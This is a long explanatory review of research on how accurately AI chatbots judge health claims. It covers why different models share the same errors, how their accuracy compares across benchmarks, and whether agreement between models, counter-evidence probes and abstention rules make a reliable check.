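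*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure called CAPA that also takes the models' accuracy into account. It has the same formula as Cohen's kappa, but defines chance agreement as the agreement expected between two independent models of the same accuracy that spread their errors evenly. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than chance, and 1 means they always agree. The full version uses the probabilities a model gives to each answer, so 51% for "false" counts differently from 99%. A simpler version uses only the chosen labels. Assuming the three models were equally accurate, the simpler version gives an average of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 per pair for the HSE counts.

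More recent models show the same pattern on a different task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two replies was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the models always fail on the same items. A standard formula turns this into an effective number of judges:

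*effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)*

Someone who consults all three models gets about as much independent evidence as 1.4 unrelated judges would provide (3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4).

On a second set of 300 pairs, the same models averaged only 71% accuracy. Condorcet's formula predicts that a majority vote would raise this to 80%. The actual majority was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average single model.

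Even the correlation between pairs of models can make unanimous errors look rarer than they are. Suppose a test has four questions. Model A fails questions 1 and 2, and model B fails questions 1 and 3. Model C could fail questions 1 and 4, or questions 2 and 3. In both cases, each model fails half the questions and each pair shares exactly one failure, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But all three models fail together on 25% of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

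Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this gap. On 330 mathematics problems, 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The HSE count of 28 shared errors avoids this problem because it covers all three models at once.

### Do stronger models err more alike?

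Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models are more likely to make the same mistake. When two models of average accuracy both got a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average, their regression implies about 74%. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, five small open models that were right on 66% of the 400 pairs had an average error correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.56 for the three leading models.

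Errors in the answer key may explain part of this trend. A strong model makes few real mistakes, so wrong labels account for a larger share of its apparent ones, and other strong models are marked wrong on the same items. Suppose two models err independently on 5% of two-answer questions and 3% of the labels are wrong. Both would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their errors would have a correlation of about 0.33, even though they shared no more real mistakes than expected by chance. Hossain and colleagues checked for this problem by reversing up to 10% of the labels, and the correlation barely changed. But they used ten weaker judges, which were wrong so often that a few bad labels made little difference.

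The statistics in *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* suggest that three models' errors overlapped heavily, although the researchers concluded that the error patterns diverged. ChatGPT-5.1 missed 5 of 233 questions, Claude 4.5 missed 8 and Gemini 3 Pro missed 9. The researchers used McNemar's test, which compares the questions that only one of two models missed. For ChatGPT and Claude, the reported p-value of 0.375 is possible only if ChatGPT alone missed one question and Claude alone missed four, so both models must have missed the other four of ChatGPT's five. The p-value for ChatGPT and Gemini, 0.219, likewise implies four shared errors. All three models must therefore have missed at least three of the same questions, whereas about 0.007 such questions would be expected if their errors were independent.

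Because the HSE researchers tested ten models, they could check whether the strongest three shared more errors than the weaker ones. But Galanina's article gives a count of unanimous verdicts only for the strongest three.

### Where shared mistakes could come from

Developers collect much of their training text from the same public websites. A health myth that is common on those sites will be common in the training text of many models, and they may all learn to repeat it. Overlapping text could also lead several models to wrongly label the same claim "disputed". If thousands of pages promote a remedy and thousands of others debunk it, a model may learn that people argue about the remedy, even though doctors don't.

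The evidence for this cause is mostly indirect. *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications* compared 11 models with an expert consensus but did not treat them as 11 independent samples, partly because their training text overlaps. This was a sensible precaution, but the paper did not measure the effect of the overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is loose. Errors can also correlate because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

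*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 of these models would provide less information than two independent ones. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. This is consistent with a cause common to all developers, such as web text, but poorly chosen questions or a faulty answer key would explain it equally well. The researchers list all three as possible explanations.

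Tuning may also lead models to make the same mistake. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further on examples and ratings of good replies. If the people who rate replies prefer cautious answers about health, models from different companies may all learn to hedge. In Галанина's article, Beskromny mentions similar tuning as one reason why errors may not be independent. The HSE results fit this explanation well, since in 26 of the 28 shared errors the models wrongly answered "disputed".

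A general habit of caution would not by itself explain why the models made the same mistakes. The published counts imply that each of the three models called at most 38 of the 80 settled statements disputed, on average. If each model had spread that many verdicts at random, all three would have called about nine of the same statements disputed, but they did so for 26. Something about those statements, such as their topic or wording, probably triggered the caution.

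There is little direct evidence on how tuning affects shared mistakes, and it is mixed. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and shared mistakes was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. Hossain and colleagues tuned three small models with GRPO, which rewards replies that score better than a model's other attempts, and the average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. But they trained the models to judge replies, so their result is weak evidence about the effects of years of commercial tuning on sensitive health questions.

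Models can also inherit mistakes from one another. A developer may train a new model on an older model's answers, a practice called distillation, or build both on the same base model. Web pages written by AI also end up in later training text. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Both were wrong on about 22% of the test, or roughly 3,100 questions, and their answers differed on only about four of these. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Separate training is very unlikely to produce such a match, so one model may derive from the other, or both from a third.

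Most of the overlap between models is less extreme, and common origin seems to explain only part of it. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, the average pair's agreement on wrong answers was 30 percentage points above chance. Coming from the same company raised agreement by about 7 points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found a similar pattern among 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation was 0.67 for models in the same family and 0.53 for models in different families. Comparing only models from different developers, as Goel and colleagues did, reduces the influence of distillation but cannot remove it, because a company can train its model on the answers of a competitor's model.

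Finally, even unconnected models may misread an ambiguous statement in the same way. *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)* (2026) describes vaccine messages in Portuguese that most of 20 models misjudged. Medical experts found no misinformation in two emotional, political messages, but 18 models flagged one and 17 flagged the other. The researchers think the models associated angry language with false content. Models also often passed short insinuations as harmless, such as a suggestion that "some vaccine" might have gone wrong.

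The rosehip verdict in the HSE test looks like an error of this kind, and Guryanov lists models interpreting ambiguous information in the same way as one likely cause. But one example can't show how many of the 28 errors came from the wording.

### Missing knowledge or a poor decision

A model can mislabel a statement because it lacks the relevant facts, or because it has them but chooses a label they don't support. More or better training text might help if three models have never encountered good evidence about rosehip, but it probably won't if they have the evidence and still answer "disputed".

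The rosehip explanations, many of which cited evidence against the claim, suggest a failure at the second step. A shared threshold could cause this. Suppose the evidence available to three models makes a statement 80%, 85% and 90% likely to be false. If each model answers "false" only above 95%, all three will be too cautious and wrongly answer "disputed". With a threshold of 75%, all three would correctly answer "false". A shared threshold would also explain why the models hedge on the same statements, since the evidence on those looks strong but not overwhelming.

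A model's written explanation doesn't necessarily describe how it reached its verdict. If the verdict comes first in the reply, the explanation cannot have influenced it. Even when the reasons come first, a model may list studies that didn't affect its verdict. The rosehip replies therefore show that the models could produce the relevant evidence, but not that they used it.

Removing the "disputed" label would be a simple way to separate the two steps. If a model that answered "disputed" switches to the correct answer when it can choose only "true" or "false", it had enough information to favor that answer. One such switch could be a lucky guess, but correct switches on most of the 26 statements would be hard to explain by luck. Tan and colleagues used a two-label prompt, and even their oldest model, ChatGPT-3.5, was right 82% of the time, compared with 57% to 69% for the HSE models. This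 comparison is weak evidence by itself because the two studies used different claims, and 75% of the Chinese ones were false, so a program that always answered "false" would have scored 75%.

### What the HSE test can separate, and what would do better

The repeats and the different temperatures let the HSE researchers separate stable errors from random ones. An error that appears only in Russian might come from too little Russian training text or from a phrase that is clearer in its English translation. An error that disappears under one of the four instructions probably comes from how the model decides, since changing the instruction adds no medical knowledge unless the new one contains some. The researchers presumably have the data for all these comparisons.

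The study cannot show whether shared errors come from overlapping training text, similar tuning or imitation. All ten models were finished products shaped by all three, and changing the prompt or temperature does not separate these influences. If an expert labeled a claim incorrectly, models that judged it correctly would also appear to share an error, whatever the prompt or temperature.

A better experiment would use open models from several developers who publish versions from before and after tuning. Researchers would give both versions the same settled statements and compare the probabilities of the three labels rather than written replies, because an untuned model often doesn't follow instructions well enough to give a usable reply. If models from different developers already favoured "disputed" on the same statements before tuning, the training text or the wording would be the likelier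 cause. If the overlap appeared only after tuning, the tuning would be the likelier cause.

Researchers could test the wording of the other statements by spelling out the missing conditions, as in the rosehip example. To test for imitation, they could train some copies of one untuned model on answers written by people and others on answers from an existing chatbot. If only the second group picked up that chatbot's particular mistakes, imitation would be the cause.

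Of the possible causes, overlapping training text is the hardest to isolate, because researchers would have to train new models from scratch on separate collections of documents, and even those can contain the same myths. A cheaper experiment would train small models on text that is identical except for one invented health claim, which some collections would repeat and others would debunk. Because the claim would be new, the researchers would know which documents in each collection contained it. They could vary how many pages supported the claim and see when separately trained models began to make the same mistake.

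## How do single models do on health claims in other tests?

The three strongest models in the HSE test each matched the experts on between 57% and 69% of the statements, on average. Error rates in other tests from 2025 and 2026 range from about 2% to 50%, and researchers used versions of DeepSeek's chatbot in tests near both ends of that range. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers asked and what they counted as an error.

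### Open and closed questions

The worst figures come from a study by Nicholas Tiller of Harbor-UCLA Medical Center and colleagues, published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. In February 2025, they asked each of five chatbots (Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok) 50 questions, with ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated the 250 answers. According to HealthDay (2026), 49.6% of the answers were problematic, with 30% rated somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

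The study rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic, but it did not measure how many contained a false statement. BMJ Future Health's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026) defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment, or to harm, if they followed it without professional guidance. The raters considered accuracy, completeness and false balance, which means presenting a settled question as if experts were divided on it. An answer about a supplement could be problematic because it left out a serious risk, even if every sentence in it was true. A wrong date in an otherwise sound answer would probably not count. The share of answers with a false statement could therefore be higher or lower than 49.6%. Some news outlets took the figure to mean that half of the answers were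 false. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes half of them as "inaccurate and incomplete", and the Naked Capitalism headline calls them wrong.

Tiller and colleagues also asked harder questions than most people would, because they wrote them to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. They acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem, though The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the study as a real-world test.

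Open questions, which typically called for a list, went much worse than closed ones, which often had a single correct answer. They produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. If half of the questions were open, the published counts give this breakdown:

| Question type | Not problematic | Somewhat problematic | Highly problematic | Problematic in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open (125 answers) | 51 | 34 | 40 | 59% |
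| Closed (125 answers) | 75 | 41 | 9 | 40% |

Some of that gap is arithmetic. If each item on a list of five has an independent 10% chance of being bad advice, 41% of such lists will contain at least one bad item. A chatbot that is equally reliable in both formats will therefore look worse when it has to write more.

BMJ Future Health also states that Grok gave 29 highly problematic answers out of 50, but that is almost certainly the count of all Grok's problematic answers. The whole study had only 49 highly problematic answers. If Grok had given 29 of them, the other four chatbots would have shared 20, and the researchers would very likely have found a significant difference in quality between the five. They found none (p = 0.566).

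In a smaller test in Warsaw, *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, Siebielec and Raciborski (2026) asked four chatbots open questions about where to find vaccine information and what the main advantages and disadvantages of universal vaccine mandates are. Two reviewers judged the answers factually correct but short on detail. The chatbots had little room for detail because the instructions asked for a list of up to 200 words, while the reviewers looked for statistics, a justification for every item and sources.

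### Vaccines are an easy topic

Between 24 and 27 March 2026, Siebielec and Raciborski also gave the same chatbots 90 multiple-choice questions in Polish from a public-health website. They used the free web versions without logging in and opened a new chat for each question. Gemini 3 got 88 right (98%), DeepSeek-V3.2 got 87 (97%), Copilot got 83 (92%) and ChatGPT-5.3 got 77 (86%). Each question had four options, so random guessing would have scored about 25%.

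All four chatbots missed the same question about the chickenpox vaccine. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since Gemini made only two mistakes on the test and DeepSeek three. The question may have had an unusually plausible wrong option, or its official answer may have been out of date, because the researchers used the questions as they stood in May 2025.

The 13 models in *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge* did slightly worse, averaging 86.0% in English. Their accuracy depended on how specific a question was. They got 93.0% of the questions about misconceptions right, but only 82.5% of those about doses and recommendations. They averaged 90.5% on influenza and 76.4% on dengue, whose vaccine is much less widely used. In about half of the 150 wrong answers the researchers examined, the model said something broadly true but didn't apply the rule for that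 vaccine. Another third involved the wrong interval between doses, a missed contraindication or the wrong age group. In one case, a model recommended two doses for people aged 15 and over, who need three.

So models are good at rejecting well-known vaccine myths, the part of the benchmark that most resembles the HSE statements. Tiller and colleagues found the fewest problems in answers on vaccines and cancer and the most in answers on nutrition, followed by athletic performance and stem cells. Tan and colleagues also found the highest error rates on food and nutrition. Vaccination was only one of the five HSE topics, and most of the others are closer to the subjects on which chatbots did badly. That alone would make the models less accurate in the HSE study than on a vaccine test.

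A likely reason is that health agencies publish a great deal of clear, consistent material about vaccines, whereas much of the online text about supplements comes from people selling them. Developers may also have paid more attention to vaccines because false claims about them drew so much criticism during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Language matters less than the kind of claim

The vaccine benchmark's averages are lower in Spanish and Chinese than in English, but the detailed results don't point to a general weakness outside English. In Spanish, the models scored 90.3% on plain questions, compared with 85.0% in English. Their Spanish average is lower because accuracy fell to 70.6% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. In Chinese, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45.5%, compared with 88.4% in English. Without it, the Chinese average would rise from 80.0% to 82.9%. A drop that large in a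 single model looks more like a technical problem, such as replies in a format the scoring program could not read, than a gap in medical knowledge.

On the 100 questions that matched across languages, which allow a fairer comparison, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did about equally well in English, Spanish and Chinese.

Garg and Fetzer (2025), in *How much does context affect the accuracy of AI health advice?*, found a clearer language effect. They asked seven models whether the evidence supported the authorised nutrition and health claims. Average accuracy was about 97% in English, 98% in Portuguese, 92% in Korean and 89% in Persian, and it tended to be lower in languages whose grammar is less like that of English.

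Every claim in that test was true, however, so a program that answered "supported" each time would have scored 100%. The Persian result shows that the models rejected more true claims in Persian than in English. It doesn't show whether they were worse at identifying false ones, because they may have been more likely to reject any claim in Persian, true or false.

The same models did far worse on public-health claims that journalists had checked, taken from a mostly American collection called *PUBHEALTH*. The error rate was about 28% for the best models and 44% for the weakest, Phi-4. About 63% of the claims labelled true or false in the original collection were true, so a program that always answered "true" would have been wrong on roughly 37% of them, a lower error rate than Phi-4's.

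The *PUBHEALTH* claims were in English, so language cannot explain why the error rate rose from 3% to at least 28%. Claims in a regulator's register follow set formulas, and many official pages repeat them. Claims in the news can depend on one study or one politician's announcement, which a model may never have read about. Garg and Fetzer also found large differences by source, with models most accurate on claims from Fox News and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and least accurate on abstracts from *Nature*. Adjusting for reading level barely changed the comparison between models, so word length was not the reason. Garg and Fetzer think it matters more that a claim of the form "The CDC says ..." is short and names its source, while an abstract puts several qualified findings into one sentence.

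### False claims inside a longer text

People may paste a hospital letter containing a false claim into a chatbot and ask what to do next, without asking it to check the claim. Mahmud Omar of the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and colleagues tested this situation in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026.

In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, models accepted false claims about 32% of the time. The researchers tested them on three kinds of material: real hospital discharge notes with one invented recommendation added, common health myths from the discussion site Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. Each came in several versions, from neutral to emotional or leading. One altered note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models treated this as ordinary guidance.

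Accounts differ on the size of the study. The University of Nebraska Medical Center gives 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also gives 20 models, but Mount Sinai's announcement gives nine models and more than a million prompts. Larger models tended to be harder to fool, with exceptions.

Reuters reports that discharge notes misled the models more often than social media posts did. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concludes that the way someone writes a claim matters more to these models than whether it is correct. That may be true, but the notes and posts differed in content as well as style. The notes contained newly invented false claims written in a doctor's style, while the Reddit posts contained familiar myths that many websites debunk. A model could recognise a myth from its training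 text but have seen nothing similar to the cold milk claim. To isolate the effect of style, researchers would need to put the same false claim in a discharge note and in a Reddit post.

The 32% applies to people who show a chatbot a document they already trust. The HSE researchers asked the models to check their statements, which signaled that the statements might be false.

### Do newer models do better?

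Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. Tiller and colleagues' chatbot answers were 14 months old when the study came out. The vaccine benchmark appeared in June 2026, but the newest OpenAI model in it was GPT-4.5, from early 2025. Garg and Fetzer left out the reasoning models available at the time, such as o3 and GPT-5, because running them on so many claims would have cost too much.

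Journal review usually takes months, so the HSE study, published in November 2026, probably used models from the first half of the year or earlier. By late October, other researchers were already publishing results for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Anyone comparing chatbots in December 2026 was therefore probably using newer models than the ones that produced the 31% figure.

On multiple-choice questions, newer models score only slightly higher than earlier ones. In the vaccine benchmark, the six newer flagship models averaged 86.8% and the seven earlier ones 83.3%. GPT-4o, one of the earlier models, had the best overall score at 90.3%, and its successor GPT-4.5 scored 87.4%. Models that already get nearly nine in ten questions right have little room to improve, and some of the remaining errors may be due to flawed questions.

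Progress is much easier to see on harder tasks, such as finding flaws in reports of clinical trials. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (November 2025), He and Bian tested whether models could check reports of randomised trials against CONSORT, a standard reporting checklist. They concluded that the models recognised items that a paper had reported well but could not reliably detect omissions or faults in method.

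Less than a year later, Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and colleagues got very different results from 15 models. Their paper, posted on the medical server medRxiv in October 2026, extends a 2008 experiment. In that experiment, 607 human reviewers assessed clinical trial reports without knowing that the researchers had planted errors in them, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients to groups. The reviewers found about 27% of the errors. According to Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, the weakest model found 53% of them in the same manuscripts and the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%.

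Because the models might have seen those manuscripts, or discussions of them, in training, Rust and colleagues added randomised trials published in 2026 that contained the same 14 types of error. Opus 5.5 found 99% of the serious errors. Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки*, an article on the Russian science site N+1, that GPT-6.1 Sol found 94% and GPT-6 Luna found 86%. The models took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per review.

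Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, scored the reviews. They come from the same developer as the winner, but they had little opportunity to favour it because they used a fixed answer key and did not know who had written each review. A bigger limitation is that the detection rate does not reflect false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to everything would find every planted error but be of little use to an editor.

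Even so, the result makes Tiller and colleagues' general claim in *BMJ Open* that chatbots "do not reason or weigh evidence" out of date. A model that can read an unfamiliar trial report and find nearly all of its serious flaws is weighing evidence in the sense that matters to someone checking a health claim.

Newer chatbots are not necessarily better at informing patients. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, Ying, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and other chatbots 11 common questions about a wrist injury. They found that the answers were still hard to read and did not make clear enough where the information came from.

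### Where doctors themselves disagree

A model can judge evidence well and still have trouble when medical authorities draw different conclusions from it. Dean Ariel, Guy Laban and Stav Andelman (named in an article on the Israeli news site Ynet, 2026) published a test of this kind in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. They based it on 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, an international campaign against unnecessary tests and treatments.

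According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), the researchers wrote 225 scenarios, matching cases in which a patient did not need a procedure with similar cases in which a patient did. A young man whose back hurts after moving furniture does not need a scan, but a woman with a history of breast cancer and new back pain at night may well need one. Six commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI answered each scenario three times, giving 4,050 answers. Another AI system graded the answers, then doctors checked the grades and settled unclear cases.

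The models recommended care in 5.4% of the cases where it was unnecessary, and advised against it in 0.6% of the cases where it was necessary. Swan (2026), in *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*, reports that the models recommended unneeded care much more often on two subjects. They recommended an unneeded ultrasound in 42.8% of answers about small thyroid nodules found by chance, and an unneeded electrocardiogram in 28.3% of answers about low-risk patients. If each of the 15 recommendations counted equally toward the average, these two account for almost nine-tenths of the advice to get unneeded care, and the error rate on the other 13 was below 1%.

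The American Thyroid Association and the American College of Radiology give conflicting advice on thyroid nodules smaller than a centimetre. A model that recommends an ultrasound may be following one group's guideline while the researchers score it by the other's.

The models also differed sharply. In the same disputed situations, one recommended the unneeded test less than 10% of the time and another 80%. The iXBT headline mentions only the 80%, the figure for the worst model on the hardest cases. A patient who asked both models would probably get opposite advice, which would at least be a warning.

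Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, reports a less favorable result. Across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians chose. Both findings can be true. Rejecting one unnecessary scan is easier than keeping a list of tests short, because each extra test can seem reasonable. The more expensive list is not always worse, since physicians sometimes order too little.

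The *Annals* test used single, calm requests, whereas real patients push back. Ariel told Ynet that models have become much better at holding their position when they recognise a possible danger, but that people can still eventually talk them out of it. The researchers have not yet tested what happens when a patient insists.

### What explains the spread

The table covers the tests in which models judged claims, answered health questions or gave advice. The HSE row gives the average for one of the three strongest models, not their unanimous verdicts.

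| Test | Models | Material | What counted as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiller and colleagues | 5 chatbots, February 2025 | 50 loaded questions | Could lead to harm or useless treatment | 50% |
| HSE, three strongest | Versions not named | 108 statements | Wrong label out of three | 31–43% |
| Garg and Fetzer, *PUBHEALTH* | 7 models, up to GPT-4.1 | 9,088 claims | Wrong label out of two | 28–44% |
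| Omar and colleagues | 20 models | False claims in longer texts | Accepting the claim | 32% |
| Vaccine benchmark | 13 models, up to GPT-4.5 | 1,886 questions | Wrong option | 14% in English, 20% in Chinese |
| Garg and Fetzer, registers | 7 models, up to GPT-4.1 | 1,975 true claims | Rejecting the claim | 3% in English, 11% in Persian |
| Siebielec and Raciborski | 4 chatbots, March 2026 | 90 questions in Polish | Wrong option | 2–14% |
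| Ariel and colleagues | 6 models | 225 scenarios | Advising unneeded care | 5% |

The tests differ in several ways at once, so comparisons within a single study are more useful for isolating causes than comparisons between rows. The largest gap, at least 25 percentage points, is between two sets of English claims that the same models judged in Garg and Fetzer's study. In Tiller and colleagues' test, the share of problematic answers was about 19 points higher for open questions than for closed ones, if the two formats were equally common. Changing the instructions in the vaccine benchmark lowered the models' scores by about 20 points in Spanish but made little difference in English. Switching from English to Persian lowered scores by about 8 points, and the gap between earlier and newer models on vaccine questions was only 3 or 4 points. That gap is probably larger for difficult claims, since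 newer models have become better at finding flaws in trials.

The choice of labels also affects the comparison with HSE. Garg and Fetzer discarded the *PUBHEALTH* claims that journalists had labelled "mixture" or "unproven", and their models had to answer true or false. Even a model inclined to hedge had to choose, and these models have enough knowledge that it would often have chosen correctly. The HSE models could also answer "disputed", and nearly all their unanimous errors were claims they wrongly labelled that way. Their unanimous "true" and "false" verdicts were about as accurate as the better multiple-choice results.

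## Can agreement between models be made a better check?

Agreement can also mislead on medical exam questions. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) studied a system that writes eight answers to each question and puts them to a vote. On three benchmarks, all eight answers matched on the first attempt for 55% to 59% of questions, and 13.4% to 22.3% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions, the answers matched for only 29% of questions, and 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

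All eight answers came from one small open model, Qwen3-8B, so their agreement should be a weaker check than agreement between HSE's three different models. Yet the error rates on the three easier benchmarks are below HSE's 31%. A likely reason is that these exam questions don't offer "disputed" as an answer.

Outside medicine, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audited 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions. In one set of results, repeated answers to the science questions were highly consistent 77% of the time, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. Models from different companies also shared confident errors more often than expected by chance.

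### Twelve different models

MedQA, one of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, allows a closer comparison. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave its 1,273 questions to twelve models from six providers. All twelve were right on 668 questions and all twelve were wrong on 12. The models may have chosen different wrong options on those 12, so at most 12 of 680 unanimous answers, or 1.8%, were wrong. Qwen3-8B's eight answers to each question agreed on a similar share of MedQA, but when they agreed they were wrong 13.4% of the time.

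Much of that gap exists because several of the twelve models are far stronger than Qwen3-8B. But even the best of them was wrong on 5.3% of MedQA questions. The models agreed unanimously on about half of the questions, and errors there were at most a third as common.

The twelve models did worse on PubMedQA, which asks whether a study's abstract supports a conclusion. Its possible answers, "yes", "no" and "maybe", are the closest to HSE's three labels. All twelve models were right on 286 of the 500 questions and wrong on 42, so up to 13% of their unanimous answers were wrong. One recurring problem was whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". Some official answers may also be flawed. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answer key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models missed across four benchmarks, although it may share the other models' mistakes.

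Voting did little to improve the answers. A majority vote of the twelve was right on 88.0% of all questions, compared with 88.3% for the best single model, because weaker models can outvote a stronger one. The best committee of four, which the researchers picked after seeing the results, reached 89.4% at about three times the cost. *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026) reports a similar gain among small models, from 77.7% for the best one to 78.9% for a vote of three. *RELIANCE* (2026), a study of reproductive-health claims on social media, advises against combining models at random because it found large differences in their ability.

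So agreement between different models seems more useful for deciding which answers to trust than for producing better ones. That leaves the question of what to do when the models disagree.

Labeling a medical claim "disputed" whenever models disagree could mislead users, because one model may simply be wrong. The user has no answer yet, and hasn't learned that doctors are divided. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested a similar rule on scientific claims. The researchers paired a language model with a smaller program that judges whether a passage supports or contradicts a claim, and labeled a claim "Not Enough Evidence" whenever the two disagreed. That label was correct for 50% of the claims, but the combined systems gave it to between 64% and 72%, and they performed worse than the language models alone.

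### Searching for evidence against the answer

Mistakes are harder to spot when models agree, so Wang and colleagues developed a counter-evidence probe. It looks for reasons to reject the agreed answer and checks whether the model still gives it.

One of their cases concerns a patient who develops pneumonia after a week in hospital with a stroke. All eight answers named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital. The probe first had the model write two to four search queries that might challenge this answer, including one about the usual causes of hospital-acquired pneumonia in stroke patients. The system then retrieved eight passages from a medical library. With those passages in view, the model answered the question eight more times, under instructions to take the challenge seriously but to change the answer only if the evidence justified it. All eight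 new answers correctly named *Staphylococcus aureus*.

A consensus "flips" if most of the new answers differ from the original one. Across the three benchmarks, wrong consensus flipped in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases and correct consensus in 3.3% to 5.5%.

The researchers then used the 746 unanimous MedQA answers to check what caused the flips. Telling the model to play devil's advocate, without giving it any documents, flipped none of them. Irrelevant documents flipped 1.0% of the wrong answers. Relevant counter-evidence with a neutral instruction flipped 12.0% of the wrong answers and 3.6% of the right ones, almost as many as the full probe flipped. The content of the documents therefore caused most of the flips.

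As a warning signal, a flip is still weak. Suppose a system gives 100 unanimous answers, 20 of them wrong. At the published rates, the probe would sort them roughly like this:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by a flip | 3–5 | 3–4 |
| Not flagged | 15–17 | 76–77 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

A flagged answer would be wrong about half the time. If the system withheld every flagged answer, its error rate would fall only from 20% to between 16% and 19%. A model that changes its answers more readily would flag more answers, both wrong and right. With Llama-3.1-8B, wrong consensus flipped in 54.2% of cases and correct consensus in up to 28.3%. In the same example, that would flag 11 wrong answers and as many as 23 right ones.

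No one has reported trying the probe on the HSE statements, and the "disputed" label could make it less useful there. A model that correctly labels a claim false might switch to "disputed" after it is given a few contrary documents. When the original verdict is "disputed", the search has to look for evidence that the question is settled instead.

### When a system should decline to answer

Wang and colleagues combine two scores instead of relying on flips alone. One is the share of the eight new answers that keep the original verdict. The other measures how well the conclusions of the original eight explanations support one another. The combined score ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the score is too low, the system gives no verdict and refers the question to a clinician.

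The researchers set the cut-off using calibration questions whose answers they know. They try twenty cut-offs, from strict to lenient. For each one, they count the errors among the answers it would let through, and calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were above a chosen limit, such as 15%. They adopt the most lenient cut-off for which this probability is low enough, using a stricter standard to account for the number of cut-offs they try.

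The resulting certificate guarantees, with at least 95% confidence, that the error rate among the answers the system gives is no higher than the limit, but it doesn't guarantee any individual answer. It assumes that the calibration questions and the later ones are independent draws from the same distribution. A certificate based on exam questions would therefore not cover claims about rosehip decoction, and a hospital would have to recalibrate whenever its mix of questions changed.

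With a limit of 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. Of all the unanimous answers, 13.4% were wrong, so the system refused almost half of the questions to lower the error rate by only about four percentage points. With more calibration questions, it could answer 89% at the same limit. It could also meet a limit of 10%, but then it answered only 22%.

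The limit applies to the average across all subjects. In emergency medicine, 19.1% of the answers that passed were wrong. Certification also requires a lot of data. Under the researchers' test, a set of 90 unanimous verdicts could include at most three errors and still pass at 15%. The HSE study had 90 unanimous verdicts, and 28 of them were wrong.

All three models in these experiments were small, and the researchers tested them only on multiple-choice questions. The probe also took a median of 114 seconds per MedQA question, on top of the 72 seconds the system needed to answer it.

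### Letting models argue

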